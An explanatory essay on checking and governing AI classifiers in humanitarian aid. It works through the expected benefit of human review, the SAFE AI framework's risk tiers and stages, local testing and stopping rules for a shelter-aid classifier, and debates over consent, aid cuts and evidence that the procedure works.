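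The value of a review depends on how likely it is to change a wrong decision, how bad that decision would have been and how often the reviewer overturns a right one. Let p be the calibrated chance of severe damage. If the reviewer is right about 90% of both damaged and sound buildings, and her verdict replaces the classifier's, the expected benefit of a review is

(1 − p) × 0.9 × C_FP − p × 0.1 × C_FN for a flagged building, and

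p × 0.9 × C_FN − (1 − p) × 0.1 × C_FP for an unflagged one.

As before, the table treats a miss (C_FN) as nine times as bad as a wasted visit (C_FP), so the classifier flags buildings with more than a 10% chance of damage. The benefit is measured in wasted visits avoided, with each miss avoided counting as nine.

| Classifier's output | Chance of damage | Benefit of 100 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90% | −72 |
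| Flagged | 27% | 41 |
| Flagged | 12% | 68 |
| Not flagged | 8% | 56 |
| Not flagged | 0.2% | −8 |

Reviewing the strongest flags does harm. Of 100 such buildings, 90 are damaged, and the reviewer would wrongly clear nine of them while preventing only nine wasted visits. The team should send crews to these buildings without a review. Reviews are worthwhile when the chance of damage is between about 1% and 50%, and most useful near the 10% threshold. A reviewer who weighed her own view against the score could avoid the harm outside this range, but the experiments suggest that many people don't do this well.

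The team might use 200 of its 240 daily reviews on the buildings nearest the threshold and the other 40 on a random sample of the remaining unflagged ones. The random reviews are meant to check the classifier, although by the formula they are a poor way to find damage. If the classifier has failed badly and 10% of the remaining unflagged buildings are damaged, a sample of 40 has a 99% chance of including at least one damaged building.

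A small failure takes much longer to measure. For example, the team might review all 130 unflagged buildings near the threshold and confirm that 10 are damaged. Over 23 days, it might also sample 920 of the other 9,200 and find one more. Each sampled building represents 10, so the estimated number of misses is 10 + 1 × 10 = 20. Because the sample contained only one damaged building, the true total could plausibly be from about 10 to 66.

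A crew needs to confirm what the reviewer finds in the random sample. If she is right 90% of the time, she will wrongly mark about four of the 40 buildings as damaged each day, far more than the number of real misses. The crew should also visit some of the buildings she considers sound, since she and the classifier both see only the image. If the team mixes the 40 into her queue and hides the classifier's output until she has answered, the team can also use the same reviews to measure how well she judges on her own.

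## The SAFE AI procedure for humanitarian organisations

An agency needs someone with the authority, time and money to set up such checks before its staff start relying on a classifier. SAFE AI, the Standards and Assurance Framework for Ethical AI, is a proposed procedure for doing this. *A Governance Framework for Humanitarians using AI* (McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) sets out its stages and who decides at each one. *SAFE AI Tools and Guidance* (2026), a companion volume by the same five authors, contains the checklists and forms.

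CDAC Network, a charity that works on communication in crises, published both in May 2026. It developed them with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, and Humanitarian AI Advisory, which one of the authors founded. The UK Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office (FCDO) funded the work and now employs another author, so the praise from two FCDO directors in the foreword is not an independent assessment. Version 1.2 replaced the May version in August, according to CDAC Network's *SAFE AI* page, so some details may have changed.

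### Risk tiers and sign-off

An agency first places its proposed use of AI in one of three tiers. Tier 1 covers internal, advisory uses that staff can easily reverse, such as summarising notes, and the whole procedure should take a day or two. Tier 2 covers systems that shape operational decisions under human oversight, and the procedure takes one to two weeks. Tier 3 covers systems that directly affect people's access to assistance, protection or information, and the procedure has no fixed duration.

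Suppose an agency runs a shelter programme in settlements with 20,000 displaced households, where storms regularly destroy homes. It wants to buy a classifier that flags households for urgent shelter aid. The purchase could be Tier 2, because an assessor visits before anyone receives a tent, or Tier 3, because a household without a flag may wait longer for that visit. Agencies in doubt must choose the higher tier, so this agency must treat it as Tier 3.

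| Stage | Main tools | Evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Problem and concept | Readiness checklists, first round of the Impact Assessment | Plain statement of the problem, reasons for using AI, named senior owner | Proceed, redesign or stop |
| 2. Design | Guides to risk, community co-design and system choice, second round of the Impact Assessment | Risks and safeguards, record of what residents changed | Proceed, redesign, pause or stop |
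| 3. Development | Procurement Guide, Technical Assurance | Contract, test results, performance baseline | Approve deployment or not |
| 4. Deployment and monitoring | Transparency Card, repeated Technical Assurance, incident process | Monitoring results, complaints, incident reports | Continue, change, pause or withdraw |

An oversight body, which can be an existing risk committee or ethics board, decides whether to deploy the system. The team that builds or buys the system must not make this decision. This separation is sensible because a team that has spent months on a purchase has a reason to want it deployed. A named senior owner remains accountable, and staff record every decision on the Transparency Card, which stays with the system until the agency withdraws it.

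### Deciding whether to use AI

In the first stage, the team must describe the problem without mentioning AI and show that it comes from an existing needs assessment. The shelter team might write that, in the two weeks after a storm, its assessors can visit 4,000 households but do not know which ones lack a safe roof. The team would use the classifier's score to decide the order of visits. An assessor decides who receives aid, unflagged households keep their place in the ordinary queue, and nobody may use the score to refuse help.

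The readiness checklists cover the organisation and the proposed use. Managers must say, for example, what AI their staff already use, who is accountable for it, whether the budget includes training and audits, and whether people would accept this use of their data. Programme, technical, data protection, safeguarding and community staff then carry out the first round of the Impact Assessment in a workshop.

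The workshop tests four red lines. The project stops if the system could do any of the following and the agency cannot prevent it:

- put affected people or staff at greater risk of harm or abuse
- spread dangerous misinformation at scale
- exclude groups in ways that nobody can detect and correct
- make the agency unacceptably dependent on suppliers

To meet the rule on exclusion, the shelter team must set aside visits to unflagged households before it buys anything.

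An agency should also stop if it cannot offer redress, if nobody is accountable, or if its main reason for using AI is urgency, cost or donor pressure. It should also stop if the system would significantly affect people who cannot opt out. Applied strictly, this last condition would rule out most aid classifiers, because people who need shelter cannot go elsewhere. The shelter team could meet it by letting households decline to be scored and reserving some early visits for those that do. Without those visits, households that declined would wait longer, and few could manage that.

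### Designing the system with residents

The second stage includes choosing the kind of system. McElhinney and colleagues list locally built models, small models for places with little computing power, models that anyone can download and adapt, and large commercial ones. They think a locally built model is often the strongest choice for a well-defined problem where errors have serious consequences, such as the shelter case. The team should also write down a simple rule, such as first visiting homes that have plastic roofs and stand on low ground, so that it can later check whether the classifier does better.

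For Tier 3, residents must have real influence over whether the agency builds the system and how it works, including the authority to pause or stop it. If the agency cannot arrange this, it must not deploy the system. It should involve residents before it decides to use AI, and pay them for their time. Residents may know, for example, that several families share one registered address, which would make a "household" in the data a poor guide to who needs a tent.

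The second round of the Impact Assessment asks for documented evidence of this influence. It also covers bias, data protection, the languages people speak, possible harm if a party to a conflict obtains the data, and a plan for withdrawing the system.

Some of the advice on human oversight is weaker. For Tier 3, the guidance recommends adding a manual step before staff can accept an output, having them record a brief reason for accepting or overriding it, and displaying the model's confidence. But confidence labels can make people more likely to follow wrong advice, as they did in the logic-puzzle experiment. A shelter assessor should therefore record her finding before she sees any score. The Tier 1 guidance also contradicts itself, since one entry makes human oversight optional and another requires a person to review every output.

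### What the supplier must show

The third stage turns these requirements into a contract and a test. The minimum terms cover what the system does and whom it affects, who owns the data and the model, liability for harmful errors, opting out where feasible, exit rights and penalties for serious breaches. The agency should treat a supplier's refusal of these terms as a red line. Tier 3 contracts must also let a third party audit the system and share its findings with bodies that check AI across the sector.

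The supplier should provide a model card (a short description of the model's purpose, data, performance and limits) and details of the data used to test it. Test data must differ from the training data, represent the people the agency serves, and be open to inspection by the agency or an independent reviewer. For the shelter classifier, the team could make this more specific by asking for:

- counts of correct flags, false positives, misses and correct non-flags, with the share of households in urgent need
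- the definition of urgent need, and whether the people who applied it had already seen the scores
- the same counts for households headed by women, older people or people with disabilities, and for each main language
- every input to the score, including indirect signs of need such as phone use
- the exact version tested, and a promise to let the agency test any update before it goes live

Suppose the supplier reports a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and 2,000 of the 20,000 households are in urgent need after a storm. The classifier would flag 3,400 households, of which 1,600 (47%) would be in urgent need. It would miss the other 400 urgent households, which are 2.4% of the 16,600 it did not flag. The team could accept these errors when using the classifier to order visits, because a false positive means an unnecessary early trip for an assessor and a missed household still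 gets a visit, but later.

### The local test

Before approving deployment, the agency carries out Technical Assurance, a set of questions based on seven characteristics from NIST's AI risk framework: reliability, safety, security, fairness, privacy, explainability and accountability. One question is how the team will assess the accuracy of what the model has learned.

McElhinney and colleagues acknowledge that they provide no minimum set of tests or performance thresholds. This is a serious gap for an agency without a statistician, which could complete every form even if its test was too small or too biased to reveal the cases the classifier misses. They list recall among the measures to track but do not explain how to estimate it when staff rarely visit unflagged households.

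The shelter team could fill the gap by visiting 1,000 randomly chosen households after a storm, using assessors who have not seen the classifier's scores. At the team's usual pace, this would take about three and a half days, and families in urgent need would get help at once. About 100 households would be in urgent need. If the classifier had flagged 80 of them, its sensitivity would probably be between 71% and 87%. If older people headed 15 of the 100 households and the classifier had flagged 12 of those, the range for that group would be 55% to 93%. The team would therefore need extra visits to judge whether the classifier treats households headed by older people fairly.

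The team can try its simple rule on the same households. Suppose the rule finds 50 of the 100 urgent cases while flagging as many households as the classifier. Across all 20,000 households, the team would then reach 1,600 urgent cases early with the classifier and 1,000 with the rule. McElhinney and colleagues cite a May 2025 industry estimate that a thorough assurance exercise costs £100,000 to £150,000. If the agency used the classifier after only one storm, assurance would cost £167–250 for each additional household reached early, before the price of the software. The cost per household would fall with each further storm, but the agency might still do better to use the rule and spend the money on tents.

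### The pilot and complaints

Under SAFE AI, the agency publishes a summary of the Transparency Card and tells residents about the system before it goes live. It then starts with a small pilot. The shelter team might require four conditions for this:

- the local test found at least 75% of urgent cases, with no group clearly worse off
- residents' representatives have agreed to the pilot
- a named manager can stop the system on any day
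- assessors can return to the simple rule the same afternoon

The organisation could pilot the classifier in a randomly chosen half of the settlements and keep the usual order of visits in the rest. Comparing how long urgent households wait in each half would show whether the classifier helps, which a test of accuracy alone cannot do.

If the pilot succeeds, the team could divide its 4,000 visits after each storm into 3,400 for flagged households, 400 for a random sample of unflagged ones, and 200 for complaints and families who declined scoring. Residents could complain by phone, at a desk or through a community worker, and would not need to know that a score exists. An assessor who has not seen the score would visit within 48 hours. The team also needs the random visits because, as Jordan's cash programme showed, receiving few complaints does not mean that a programme has missed few households.

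### When to stop

For Tier 2 and Tier 3 systems, SAFE AI combines continuous performance tracking with a formal quarterly review. The agency must choose a minimum performance level. When performance falls below it, staff look for the cause, review all outputs themselves and suspend the system if they cannot fix it in time. A quarterly review would come too late for a list that guides visits for two weeks, so the shelter team needs a weekly rule.

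It could pause the classifier if at least 10 of the 200 unflagged households in a week's random sample turn out to need urgent help. The table shows how often this would happen.

| Unflagged households in urgent need | Chance of a pause that week |
|---|---|
| 2.4% (as expected) | 2% |
| 5% | 55% |
| 8% | 96% |

The rule would rarely interrupt a classifier that performs as expected. It would almost always catch a severe failure within a week, but could take longer to catch a moderate one.

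Some events should stop the system whatever the error rate. For the shelter team, these would include an untested supplier update, a leak of household locations, and any use of the score to refuse aid. SAFE AI also lists new displacement, changes in the data, and staff working around the system as reasons to reassess it.

Staff should log a suspected incident without waiting for proof. If the system is Tier 2 or Tier 3, they should also tell the accountable manager within 24 hours. The manager protects the people affected before investigating, which may mean suspending the system or reversing decisions. McElhinney and colleagues add that a complex system with no recorded problems deserves scrutiny. This is good advice because the shelter classifier would miss about 400 urgent households even when working as expected.

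### What agencies do now

Most aid workers seem to use AI without any such procedure. Nhando (2026), in *Uncovering the Humanitarian and Nonprofit Sector's AI Governance Crisis*, cites a survey of 2,539 aid workers in 144 countries, in which 93% had used AI tools and 70% used them at least weekly, but only 22% worked in organisations with a formal AI policy. Three-quarters of the respondents were in sub-Saharan Africa, the Middle East and North Africa, or Asia and the Pacific.

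The gap is worrying, but the survey may overstate it. Nhando does not explain how the researchers recruited respondents, and people who already use AI are probably more willing to answer questions about it. The 93% figure also mostly reflects tools such as ChatGPT, which 69% of respondents used, so it is weak evidence of how many agencies use classifiers to allocate aid. Even an agency with a formal policy may not have tested its classifiers.

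Large agencies have their own standards. McElhinney and colleagues say that, in its guidance, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) calls for AI in crises to meet higher standards of accountability and avoidance of harm, and that the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, stresses data dignity and community trust. An agency still has to turn these broad principles into tests and limits. McElhinney, Mazumder and Tjalve argue in an earlier briefing, *The governance gap in humanitarian AI*, that individual agencies' policies cannot close the governance gap alone.

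In *I'm a humanitarian leader who's all in on AI. Here's why* (Annan, 2026), the head of research at the International Rescue Committee (IRC) describes a six-month test of an AI assistant for Signpost, the IRC's information service for people in crisis. Staff in four countries scored the answers for safety, respect for the client's needs and sensitivity to trauma. The pass rate rose from 52% to 77%, and staff said they worked about 70% faster.

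Because nearly a quarter of the answers still failed, the IRC had a person handle every response and kept the most sensitive questions away from the model. But review does not remove all the errors. If reviewers caught 80% of the failures, about 5 of every 100 answers sent to clients would still be unacceptable. Annan does not report how many they actually caught.

### Aid cuts and the case for faster adoption

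Annan argues that humanitarian agencies should be among AI's strongest advocates. She writes that aid has fallen by 25% since 2024, that almost 260 million people need assistance, and that hundreds of thousands of preventable deaths are likely by 2030. If a tool lets agencies reach more people for the same money, delaying its use also causes deaths. She supports adoption only with evidence and oversight, and wants agencies to publish their failures.

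Some of the benefits are still forecasts. The IRC hopes that a tool for finding unvaccinated children will reduce the cost per child by 25% and find 10 to 20% more children, but its pilots in Somalia have not started. One practitioner told the SAFE AI team that costs are usually very high at first and any benefits come later. Another said that meaningful use of AI was beyond the reach of many humanitarian organisations.

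Nhando objects that people who depend on aid cannot give valid consent to the use of their data, because they could lose food or shelter if they refuse. She points to a cyberattack on the World Food Programme in June 2026 that exposed the names, identity numbers and locations of people in about 600,000 households in Gaza. Careful purchasing may not prevent such harm. In 2022, attackers reached ICRC data on more than 515,000 people through a supplier that had passed every standard review.

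The problem of consent is a strong argument for collecting less data, forbidding other uses of it and giving people a way to get help without being scored. An agency that cannot offer these protections should not treat a signed consent form as a substitute. The problem also applies to paper forms, so it is not a decisive argument against classifiers in particular.

Capacity is the harder problem, because aid cuts make the classifier and the checks on it more valuable but leave less money for both. If the shelter team lost a quarter of its 4,000 visits, it could no longer reach all 3,400 flagged households. Moving the 400 random visits to flagged households would bring early help to about 180 more families in urgent need, but the team could no longer tell whether the classifier was missing many others. A manager could reasonably reduce the random sample after several good rounds. If she cannot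 fund any random visits, she cannot show that the classifier meets Annan's own conditions. In that case, the simple rule, which residents can understand and challenge, is probably safer.

### Evidence that the procedure works

Neither SAFE AI document evaluates whether the procedure changes decisions or reduces errors. In fieldwork on co-design in Kakuma refugee camp and Kalobeyei settlement in Kenya, the authors found that power differences between aid providers and recipients, more than a lack of knowledge about AI, made participation superficial. This finding supports giving residents real authority, but the fieldwork did not test the full procedure.

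Under SAFE AI, each agency currently sets its own performance limits and judges whether it has met them. Independent audits belong to a second phase that is still being planned. McElhinney and colleagues nonetheless say that SAFE AI is not self-assessment, because outsiders set the standards and could inspect the records.

CDAC Network could test the procedure fairly cheaply before then. It could give purchasing teams the same set of made-up proposals, some with hidden faults such as a test on the wrong population or no plan to look for missed cases. Half the teams would use SAFE AI and half their usual process. The results would show whether the forms help teams find serious faults and whether they lead teams to reject sound proposals. To learn whether SAFE AI reduces errors in the field, researchers would have to follow real projects and visit people whom the classifiers did not flag.
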